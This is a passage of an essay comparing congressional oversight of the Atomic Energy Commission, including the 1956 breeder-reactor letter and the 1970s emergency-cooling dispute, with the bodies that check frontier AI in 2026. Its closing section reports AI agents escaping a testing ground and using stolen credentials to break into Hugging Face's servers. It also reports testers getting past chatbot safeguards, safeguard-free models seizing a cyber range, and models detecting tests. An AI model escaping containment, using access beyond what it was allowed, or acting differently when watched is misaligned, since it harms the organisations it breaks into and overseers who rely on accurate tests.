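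On civilian matters, the committee seems to have kept control mainly because of its legal standing and other members' lack of interest. The law sent every important bill to the same 18 people, and few other members cared enough to object. Some may have ignored the subject because it looked too hard, in which case technical difficulty also protected the committee's control. Others probably ignored it because their districts had no reactor. The two motives are impossible to separate now, but a member's failure to try to understand reactors is poor evidence that politicians were unable to.

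The House Appropriations Committee minded the Joint Committee's hold on nuclear policy. It controlled the AEC's money and reportedly thought of the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer". The Senate let up to three Joint Committee members sit with its own appropriators when they considered the AEC's budget, but the House appropriators never agreed to this. In June 1956, the House appropriators heard about a serious reactor safety problem before the Joint Committee did.

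### Getting information out of Lewis Strauss

The strongest argument for the Joint Committee is that it forced information out of the executive branch as no other committee did. It insisted on seeing documents before a decision was made, which gave it time to change the outcome. Green and Rosenthal thought it had made unprecedented inroads into executive privilege, the claim that presidents and their officials may keep their deliberations from Congress. A larger or less trusted committee might have obtained much less information.

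The committee's hardest opponent was Lewis Strauss, a mostly self-educated former shoe salesman who had made a fortune as an investment banker. Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 and advised President Eisenhower on atomic energy. He argued that he could not give the president confidential advice if he had to share it with the committee. Strauss and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who became the committee's chairman in 1955, disliked each other intensely, and Anderson thought Congress was entitled to take part in the executive branch's work.

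The committee and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) clashed most sharply over a breeder reactor that a group of companies planned to build at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. It would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. In November 1955, the core of a much smaller experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test. The AEC's outside safety advisers reviewed the Michigan plan and reported on June 6, 1956, that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard".

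The AEC did not send this letter to the Joint Committee. On June 28, Strauss told a House Appropriations subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant a construction permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions to the same subcommittee while asking for more research money. He also told Anderson about the letter because he feared the AEC would ignore it.

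Anderson demanded a copy of the letter. The commissioners sent one on July 13 and asked the committee to keep it "administratively confidential", but the committee returned it the same day. Anderson wrote that people living near reactors, and their state and local governments, had a right to know the facts about the hazards. He had already given the substance of the letter to Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams. When Williams asked the AEC for a copy, it refused. The AEC then told Anderson that confidentiality had been only a request, which his committee was "not bound to honor".

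In this dispute the closed committee helped outsiders. Williams was governor of the state where the companies wanted to build the reactor, and without Anderson he would have had to rely on the AEC and on reports of Murray's testimony.

The AEC's staff had a reasonable case for withholding the letter. They thought it would mislead people who had not followed the discussions behind it, and Mazuzan and Walker's account suggests that the advisers disagreed among themselves. Harvey Brooks, who led their work on this type of reactor, was about 95 percent confident that more experiments would settle the doubts, but some of his colleagues were only 50 percent sure. Brooks thought the advisers should describe the risks and leave the AEC "to decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept". But Weinberg and Dahl both held that experts have no special right to make that choice, which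 is a reason to let elected politicians see the advice.

Even so, the episode is weaker evidence for the committee than it first appears. The committee had a legal right to be informed, but it couldn't use that right to request the letter because no member knew the letter existed. Murray revealed it first to a rival committee with no special role in nuclear policy. Anderson also had other reasons to attack Strauss. It was an election year, and Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build its own reactors instead of leaving the job to companies. The AEC granted the permit anyway in August. The plant's fuel partly melted in October 1966, without a dangerous release of radiation.

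The committee was less keen on publicity when its own authority was at stake. On July 27, 1956, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956) wrote to Eisenhower objecting to atomic cooperation agreements with other countries. It conceded that the Attorney General's opinion allowing them might rest on a strict, literal reading of the 1954 act, but said neither the committee nor Congress had intended this. It asked the president to suspend the agreements, and said its reasons were too long to include. Anderson marked the letter secret, so other members of Congress could not see the committee's account of what Congress had intended.

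Strauss declined another term in 1958. Eisenhower then nominated him for secretary of commerce. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, his disdainful answers at the confirmation hearing alienated more senators. The Senate rejected him in 1959. His successor at the AEC, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the Joint Committee that he shared its view of how the agency should work.

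### Sharing the AEC's aims

McCone kept his word. He repeatedly helped the committee develop and manage programs, even if that meant opposing the budget policy of the president who had appointed him. The committee now had the cooperative chairman it wanted, but it was also partly responsible for whatever he did.

In 1953, Time's *The Congress Dangerous Deadlock* called the committee an effective "board of directors" for the atomic program. The comparison is apt because a board supervises a company's managers but also wants the company to grow. In late 1949, after a fairly passive start, the committee began pressing a cautious AEC to expand. The committee listed the hydrogen bomb, nuclear-powered ships, civilian reactors, the breeder and the use of radiation to preserve food among the projects it had "expedited and supported." Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's "positive sense of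 mission" set it apart from other committees even more than its unusual structure did.

The committee often led and the AEC followed, so it would be too simple to say that the agency had captured its overseer. The committee often criticized the AEC, but usually for moving too slowly, according to Power Magazine. That sort of oversight can expose delay and waste, but it is much less likely to reveal that a project should be smaller or should not exist, because no one on either side wants to ask.

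This arrangement gave the AEC a powerful ally. In its early years the Joint Committee generally defended the agency against the House Appropriations Committee, and once kept the Senate sitting until dawn to win a compromise on the agency's budget. The AEC also turned to the Joint Committee for help when the White House wanted to cut or redirect its programs.

Some members also had local reasons to support the atomic program. From 1955 to 1970, three of the five Democratic senators on the committee came from New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, the states with the AEC's big wartime sites at Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge. Green and Rosenthal found that geography seldom divided the committee. That may be because a larger program could satisfy everybody, in which case the lack of conflict is not very reassuring.

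People also moved between the two bodies. James Ramey was a lawyer for the AEC before he became the committee's staff director in 1956. In that job he telephoned the AEC to ask for the Michigan safety letter. President Kennedy nominated him as an AEC commissioner in 1962, and he served for about ten years. His experience on each side must have been useful to the other. But a staff director who may later want a job at the agency has a reason to avoid making too many enemies there.

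Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC, and he wanted a law to settle it. Without a clear division, the committee could not easily blame the AEC for a bad decision, because the committee might have helped make it in private.

The committee also depended on the AEC to tell it what it could make public. Members kept the AEC's documents secret until the AEC declassified them, and often asked the agency's classification experts to check their speeches and articles before using them.

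## How outsiders broke the committee's hold, 1970 to 1977

In late 1970, engineers in Idaho tested a small model of a reactor's emergency cooling system, and almost none of the water reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the test program but did not tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about the result, although the law required it to keep the committee informed. Congress abolished both bodies within seven years of the test.

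The test mattered because of a problem the AEC had recognized in 1966. The agency had relied on the containment building, the heavy structure around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melted. But reactors were getting much bigger, and experts came to think that molten fuel in a large one might break through the building. Safety then depended on emergency cooling to keep the fuel from melting.

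In October 1967, a task force led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge reported that containment might fail. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published the report, but its press release did not mention the findings. It also withdrew the report's catalogue number, which made copies harder to get. Anyone could legally read the report, but they first had to learn that it existed. This account comes from J. Samuel Walker's detailed history, sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

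### Water that never reached the core

The Idaho researchers used an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape and then injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break as the original water.

A real system might have done better than the model, which had only one cooling loop. Commercial plants had two to four, which gave the emergency water more ways to reach the core. But the AEC judged plants with computer programs that had not predicted the result. One scientist who worked on the tests was fairly sure that a real core could be flooded but could not say how large the safety margin was.

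Researchers at Oak Ridge soon found problems with the fuel as well. Manufacturers said that its metal cladding would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. In the Oak Ridge tests, it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950. The cladding could also swell much more than industry tests had suggested, and might then block the flow of water.

The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho to test emergency cooling with real nuclear fuel. In 1967 its contractor expected the tests to begin in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected them in late 1974. Poor management and a redesign caused much of the delay. Money was also short, because both the AEC and the Joint Committee wanted a breeder reactor quickly. Spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968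 and 1971.

Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review of the failed tests, found that the laboratory had taken the model apart and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the 12 researchers on the supporting work were about to lose their jobs. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

The AEC tried to keep the results to itself, but two members of the Joint Committee heard about the problem while visiting the Idaho site. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg then hurriedly wrote to John Pastore, the committee's chairman. The committee released the letter, critics demanded the details, and the *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page on May 26, 1971.

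As with the Michigan safety letter in 1956, the committee had been unable to use its right to information until somebody told a member what to ask for. Still, its members could visit the site, and outsiders learned of the problem partly because the committee published Seaborg's letter. The committee was also pressing the AEC to license plants faster, which was one reason the AEC had wanted to keep quiet.

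### A physicist, an economist and sixty citizens' groups

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, had recently turned its attention to nuclear power. Its leading critics of emergency cooling, the MIT physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, were not reactor engineers.

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that limited cladding temperature in an accident to 2,300 degrees. The next month UCS published a report in which it called emergency cooling "likely to fail" and demanded a halt to new operating licences. According to Walker's NRC history, the report contained no new technical information, but it put the problem in terms journalists could easily grasp, and the television networks covered it. In a second report that autumn, UCS said the 2,300-degree limit was too high.

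William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety program at Oak Ridge, privately told the AEC much the same thing. His staff doubted that the limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Some of the AEC's own specialists therefore agreed with part of the critics' argument, though they did not share the alarm in the UCS reports.

In November 1971 the AEC announced a public hearing on the interim rules. According to the NRC's short history, the AEC hoped to settle the technical issues there so they would not delay individual plants. In December, the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant in New York said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant one.

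The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973, with about six months of sessions. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups for which UCS did the technical work. The record included 20,000 pages of transcript and about as many of documents. Ford and Kendall say that no earlier hearing had let the public investigate how the AEC made its safety policy. The citizens' groups could now check the AEC but had no share in its decisions, and even the board that heard the evidence consisted of AEC employees.

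The AEC's outside safety advisers had been asking for more research on core melting since 1966, but they did not want to take part in the questioning. In January 1972, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) told the AEC's chairman that the public should receive the committee's advice only in written consensus reports. A consensus report could not show the public how sure each adviser was, which had mattered in 1956, when the advisers disagreed about the Michigan reactor.

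Researchers from the laboratories were more forthcoming, and some testified. In September 1972, Robert Gillette reported in a four-part series in *Science* that many of the people doing the AEC's safety research shared the critics' doubts. He described years of delayed experiments and poor communication between the researchers and the AEC's regulators.

UCS depended on these insiders for nearly all its facts. AEC contractors had run the Idaho and Oak Ridge tests, and no citizens' group could have afforded to repeat them. But the researchers needed the critics too. The AEC controlled their budgets, and a letter like Cottrell's could easily have gone no further than its recipient. Kendall and Ford could publish what they liked without risking a laboratory job, and they could make officials answer questions on the record.

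In December 1973 the AEC issued permanent rules that lowered the limit slightly, to 2,200 degrees. The critics never won a halt to licensing. *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), in the Environmental Law Reporter, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or cut their power, in a case brought by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. UCS also kept challenging the agency. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) describes how it joined the Sierra Club in November 1974 in charging that the AEC's reactor safety study, led by Norman Rasmussen, seriously underestimated the danger.

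The Idaho laboratory finally tested emergency cooling with a nuclear core in December 1978. The water cooled the fuel better than the computer programs had predicted, so the critics' phrase "likely to fail" was probably too strong. But the critics were right that the AEC was licensing plants before anyone had shown that their emergency cooling worked, and it takes much less training to find out whether a test has been done than to predict its result.

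### Weinberg leaves Oak Ridge

Alvin Weinberg was an insider, but he lost his job while his laboratory, Oak Ridge, was raising these doubts. In a passage from his 1994 autobiography that Energy From Thorium reproduces, he recalls being at odds with Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, and says that Oak Ridge was "being troublesome over the question of reactor safety". Chet Holifield, a leader of the Joint Committee, grew exasperated and left Weinberg speechless by telling him that if he was concerned about the safety of reactors, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy".

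In his notes on the same book, the nuclear engineer Nick Touran places the exchange on page 199 and adds that Weinberg's deputy, Floyd Culler, defended him. Afterwards Weinberg was so angry that he had dinner with Nader, which he was not proud of. He was dismissed soon after, which shocked him.

Weinberg recorded Holifield's words from memory some 20 years later, and Holifield may have remembered the conversation differently. The words do not prove that Weinberg lost his job over safety, because he was also promoting a breeder reactor fuelled by molten salt, while Shaw and the Joint Committee had committed themselves to one cooled by liquid sodium. Weinberg mentions both disputes without separating them. Holifield had no formal power to dismiss him, since a private company, Union Carbide, ran the laboratory for the AEC.

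But other researchers at the laboratories could see that Weinberg had lost his post after pressing the subject, even though he was one of the best-known reactor scientists in the country and wanted nuclear power to succeed. A junior engineer would have thought hard before testifying.

### Changing the rules

Other opponents got results without mastering reactor engineering. In the late 1960s they complained that nuclear plants were harming fish by returning heated water to rivers and lakes, usually 10 to 20 degrees warmer than before. The AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. In January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its major decisions.

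Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC under the new law. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's procedures did not comply, because they let licensing boards ignore environmental issues other than radiation unless someone raised them. The AEC had to examine such issues itself. The judges could decide whether the AEC had followed the law without deciding whether any reactor was safe. James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman the next month, decided not to appeal, and the agency had to rewrite its rules and review many plants again.

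The Joint Committee was meanwhile losing some of its authority over the AEC. It was used to having the last word on how the agency organized its staff, but in 1973 a new AEC chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division without the committee's approval, and Shaw left. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members were annoyed while others admired her firmness. The committee was too divided to stop her. Members also disagreed about whether to expand the committee's jurisdiction to all kinds of energy.

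Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. About 2,000 of its employees went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and more than 6,000 to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which worked on all energy sources. Critics had long said that one agency could not both promote reactors and judge their safety, and the AEC itself had asked for the separation in 1973. The oil crisis that began that autumn also made an energy agency devoted to a single technology look odd. James Everett Katz says in a 1984 book, quoted by the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, that supporters of rival energy sources joined the attack on the nuclear program during the shortages.

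The House changed its own rules the same month. A select committee under Richard Bolling had proposed taking jurisdiction over all civilian nuclear power away from the Joint Committee. The House adopted a weaker plan that let its Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs study and review civilian nuclear energy, including waste, while the Joint Committee kept control of bills on the subject.

The House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs used its new right in *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1976), which included two days on how companies guarded nuclear material. That part filled 543 pages. A few months later, one of the committee's subcommittee chairmen and several other members asked Congress's auditors, the GAO, to examine a pamphlet about nuclear energy that a government agency had distributed before a California referendum on the subject. The Joint Committee would have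 been unlikely to request such a review, because it had spent decades promoting nuclear power.

The Joint Committee made some concessions. It unanimously backed Symington's 1974 bill on annual reports to Congress, although the Office of Management and Budget's file shows that he had first wanted two reports in each session. In 1976, after three General Electric engineers and one from the NRC resigned over safety, it held long public hearings on their claims, though the critics it heard were again former insiders. The first volume of the committee's *Investigation of Charges Relating to Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1976) has 1,037 pages.

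By then some opponents wanted to abolish the committee. Late in 1976 Common Cause, a group that campaigned for more open government, published *Stacking the Deck*, a 38-page report that called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". According to Electrical World's *Industry wins nuclear battles, but war goes on*, Common Cause also argued that the committee might be unconstitutional and objected to its unique power to draft legislation. People could judge these objections without knowing anything about reactors.

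### January to September 1977

The committee lost its power months before it legally ceased to exist. In early January 1977, the House adopted rules for the new Congress that took away the committee's authority over legislation and divided it among several House committees. The Senate reorganized its committees in February.

The statute followed more slowly. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) records that the Senate passed the abolition bill on March 31. The House passed an amended version on August 5, and the Senate accepted the changes that day. President Carter signed it on September 20. (The Congressional Research Service blurs the sequence by illustrating the August vote with a newspaper report from January 5.)

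The law still required the executive branch to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" about nuclear matters, now through the committees that had taken over the subject. Those committees also received the Joint Committee's files, and if two of them had a claim to the same file, each could have a copy.

### Why the committee fell

Counter-experts like Kendall and Ford damaged the AEC's reputation, and through it the committee's. The NRC's short history says that the AEC's hasty response to the cooling problem supported the charge that it cared more about promoting reactors than about safety. After that, members of other committees had a respectable reason to ask for a share of the oversight. But the counter-experts cannot have been the immediate cause of the committee's loss of power, since they did their most important work between 1971 and 1973, when it still had all its powers.

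Falling confidence in nuclear power is a more complicated explanation, because voters had not turned against it. In 1976, the industry's supporters won ballot measures in all seven states that voted on the issue, including California and Ohio. But utilities had become much warier, mainly because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but fewer than ten in 1975 and 1976 combined. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* calls the industry's history a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story". Many House Democrats had also lost confidence, and a newspaper account of the January vote said that liberals wanted to slow nuclear development.

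The committee had also lost many of its defenders. Of the 18 members it listed in October 1974, seven had left Congress by the following January, including Holifield and Craig Hosmer. By January 1977, Pastore, Symington and one other had also left. Michels would have expected such experienced leaders to be hard to dislodge, and Holifield was not really dislodged, since he retired after more than 30 years in the House. But the committee had depended on a few forceful men for much of its influence, and it lost their knowledge when they left.

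General reform of Congress may best explain the timing. The Senate's reorganization of February 1977 also eliminated its committee on space, another technical subject, though that committee had had no comparable scandal. The joint committees on taxation and on the economy survived, but neither could send bills to the floor. Other members seem to have objected mainly to a small group controlling legislation they wanted to write themselves, and less to joint committees or experts.

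In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones combine several of these causes. They call the nuclear establishment a policy monopoly, a small group that controls a subject with the help of a favourable public image that keeps others from interfering. If the image worsens, opponents can take the subject to courts, regulators or rival committees, which brings more criticism. According to Baumgartner's *Agendas and Instability proposal*, the book follows several issues over 50 to 80 years and treats civilian nuclear power as its fullest case.

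Baumgartner and Jones sorted magazine articles by whether their titles were favourable to nuclear power, and did much the same for congressional hearings. Coverage turned from mostly favourable to mostly critical around 1970, well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Hearings also became more critical and spread to more committees. This fits what happened with the cooling tests, when bad publicity encouraged other bodies to get involved. It is weaker evidence of causation, because a title is a crude measure of an article, and because the Interior Committee was bound to hold more hearings on nuclear power once the House had given it the right to study the subject.

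Technical criticism probably made the committee vulnerable, and a change of rules removed it. The critics needed some mastery of the subject, because their charge that the AEC was hiding something would have been much weaker without the test results, but House members didn't need any to vote on the rules in January 1977.

### Did several committees do better?

Outsiders found it easier to be heard. In the 1979–80 Congress, a House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations examined how much oil nuclear power was saving. Edward Markey, who presided, invited three witnesses who thought the industry exaggerated the savings, two who would defend it, and an Energy Department analyst who had made his own estimate. One of the critics, George Weil, had handled the control rod when the first reactor started in 1942. Members heard the disagreement themselves, whereas the Joint Committee had usually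 tried to settle its differences before reporting.

Whether the new committees were better at finding danger is much less clear. On September 24, 1977, four days after Carter signed the abolition law, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time and nobody was hurt. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen again. Their warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who made much the same mistake in March 1979. There is no sign that any congressional committee had noticed the problem, though the Joint Committee might well have missed it too. The episode suggests that dividing oversight among more politicians doesn't help much if none of them learns of such incidents.

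Congress lost expertise when it broke up the committee, whose staff had known the subject well. Atomic Insights complains that Congress lost people who understood the advantages of nuclear-powered ships and that the Navy stopped building nuclear cruisers. The ships' cost could explain that decision as easily as ignorance, and the committee's staff had strongly supported the nuclear navy. But a committee that covers a dozen subjects will struggle to keep many specialists in one of them.

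Dividing the Joint Committee's work also helped outsiders much less with weapons than with power plants. Ordinary members now had several committees to approach about reactor safety, but the Joint Committee's files stayed classified and the size of the arsenal secret.

### The proposal to bring the model back

In July 2004, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It suggested either a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each house that controlled both policy and funding. It wanted the committees to be small and their members to serve indefinitely. A spokesman quoted in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* said the atomic energy committee had "a lot of prestige" and a lot of power. A senior Republican aide in the Senate thought that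 committee had not been very effective and that a joint committee would weaken oversight.

Neither house adopted the model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the two intelligence committees had held the same right to be kept "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s. Missing wording therefore could not explain any poor oversight by them. The Joint Committee had also been able to delay agency decisions before they took effect, and the rest of Congress mostly left it alone. Many more members cared about terrorism in 2004 than had ever cared about reactors, so they were unlikely to leave intelligence to a small committee.

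The commission said that secrecy, though necessary, could harm oversight, and asked the government to publish its total spending on intelligence. Congress required this in 2007. The figure is a single number, but people no longer need a committee seat or a security clearance to see whether it has gone up.

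## Who can check the most advanced AI systems in 2026

Most of the people who check frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, cannot order developers to hand over their files the way Congress could order the Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies build the models and own the records, and Weber warned that a firm's secrets are even harder to get at than a ministry's.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing ground. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, recounts that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Hugging Face could study the damage on its own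 servers, but anyone who wanted to know what the agents had done before the break-in had to ask OpenAI.

### Five bodies and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organization inside a government department. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and has an advisory panel of scientists. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, and the White House has a framework for reviewing them before release. METR is a nonprofit that companies invite to evaluate their models and safeguards. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.

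| Body | Who appoints its members | Technical background | What they may see | What they may publish | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | More than 100 technical staff, many from AI companies and universities | Models before release, if the companies agree | Its research, though it keeps much of it private | Ministers; companies may also ignore its findings |
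| EU AI Office and scientific panel | The European Commission | Officials and technical specialists, with up to 60 independent experts on the panel | Documents, models and source code, by legal demand | Findings, but not trade secrets | The Commission's leaders and the EU courts |
| US testing arrangements | The Commerce Department and the White House | A small technical center with about $10 million a year | Models up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary framework | Some test results, but so far not the framework | The commerce secretary and the president |
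| METR | METR itself | AI researchers, some of whom have worked at AI companies | Whatever the company agrees to show | Its own reports, within terms agreed with the company | Nobody, but the company can end its access |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | A machine-learning professor as chair, with directors from other fields | The company's safety processes and test results | Little in practice, since OpenAI writes the safety reports | The foundation's board |

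Only two of these bodies clearly have the power to keep a model from the public. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict the sale of a model or recall the model. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. But the committee's members belong to the board that controls the company, and their fellow directors choose them.

The American framework is voluntary in name, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice.

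### Hiring people who understand the models

Britain's AI Security Institute has deliberately hired from the industry it checks. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the American center's funding for the year at about $10 million. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, the British institute gets almost nine times as much.

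The institute still cannot match what companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down or gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Some call their time there a "tour of duty". This suggests that a government can attract good people who care about the work, but people on a tour of duty eventually leave, and the institute has to keep replacing them.

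Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from the companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. In September 2026 the government also made her vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The sale was expensive for him, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 looked likely to reach $900 billion.

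The director, however, is a generalist. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes Henry de Zoete, who got the job in August, as a long-standing government adviser who had also founded a technology company. Most of the first Atomic Energy commissioners were generalists too.

People move between the institute and AI companies in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving for family reasons and will start a nonprofit research organization in California. Matt Clifford, who built the taskforce that became the institute, took a job at Anthropic and then gave up the chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stresses that nobody has accused him of doing anything improper, and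 adds that customers, suppliers and policymakers keep turning out to be "the same small group of people".

Two departures, one of them to a nonprofit, are too few to show how often overseers go to work for the companies. But an official who might want a job at Anthropic has the same reason to stay on good terms with it that the Joint Committee's staff had with the AEC.

Recruits from the companies bring inside information as well as training. Someone who left OpenAI last year knows roughly how its teams work and which internal tests to ask about. That knowledge goes out of date, as Harry Collins' knowledge of physics did, and probably faster in AI.

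The EU's AI Act requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of every AI company. This makes conflicts of interest less likely, but it rules out the people who currently build frontier models. The panel will have to rely more on documents, so the Commission's legal right to demand them matters more.

The British institute does not seem short of skill, despite its problems with pay. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In the spring of 2026 they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and reported the problem to the company. Showing that a model is safe would be much harder than finding one way to misuse it, and neither the institute nor the companies can do that reliably.

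### What the testers learned with the safeguards off

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network used to test how well a model can hack. Zero Energy had stronger security than an earlier range that a model first completed in April, and its designers had not planted a way in.

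Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

Even a skilled ordinary user could not have run this test, because the public versions of the models have safeguards meant to block hacking. The testers used versions with those safeguards disabled, so they could measure what the models can do, which matters if someone later steals a model or finds a way around its safeguards.

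The result was also fairly easy to judge, because the model either took control of the network or did not, and the testers did not need to be able to find the route themselves. This kind of result resembles the track records that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. But specialists had to design the network and notice that a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. A layperson reading only the success rate would have missed the error.

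Another limit of the test is that nobody was defending the network, as a real company's security staff might. The result also does not show how often the public versions would help a criminal. It is good evidence of a dangerous ability but much weaker evidence of how a model will behave, especially since some models can detect when they are being tested.

To understand why a model behaves as it does, testers would need to know more about how the company trained it. The New York Times reported in May that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create their top models. But the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies explain some of their methods in joint projects but withhold the details of training. Outsiders cannot tell how much the institute knows, because it shares a lot of its research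 only with certain government agencies and companies.

### Seven pages that Americans may not read

In the United States, the government has kept its rules for reviewing frontier models secret. The White House finished its voluntary framework by the deadline of August 1, 2026, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

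Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government first released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

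In mid-September the nonprofit narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms companies accept when they join a related information clearinghouse, the names of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both schemes. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the office refused despite an agreement reached in September.

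The government did have to list the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited three exemptions for it, which cover classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal advice and deliberation.

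There may be a good reason to keep some of those seven pages secret. If the framework sets out the exact tests a model must pass, a company could train its model to pass them, and a hostile government might learn which abilities worry American officials most. The argument is much weaker for the names of the partners or the legal basis of the scheme. The exemption for internal deliberation also fits a finished policy badly, since US courts have long refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they actually apply. (The exemption for classified information would be enough on its own if a court accepted it.)

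Technical difficulty cannot explain this refusal, because nobody needs to understand machine learning to read who reviews a model, how long they have and what law allows the review. The companies that take part have to know at least the terms that apply to them, so the secrecy mainly keeps this information from the public, independent researchers and other governments. Weber objected to this kind of official secrecy.

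### A regulator that can demand answers

The European Commission has been able to use its full powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from companies and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. The scientific panel can start this process by sending the AI Office an alert about a model it considers dangerous. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

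By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report that The Next Web relayed. Each company had disclosed that its agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes the tests in which the agents got out. If the courts agree, the Commission will be able to inspect models on the market but may have trouble investigating what companies do with newer ones in their own laboratories.

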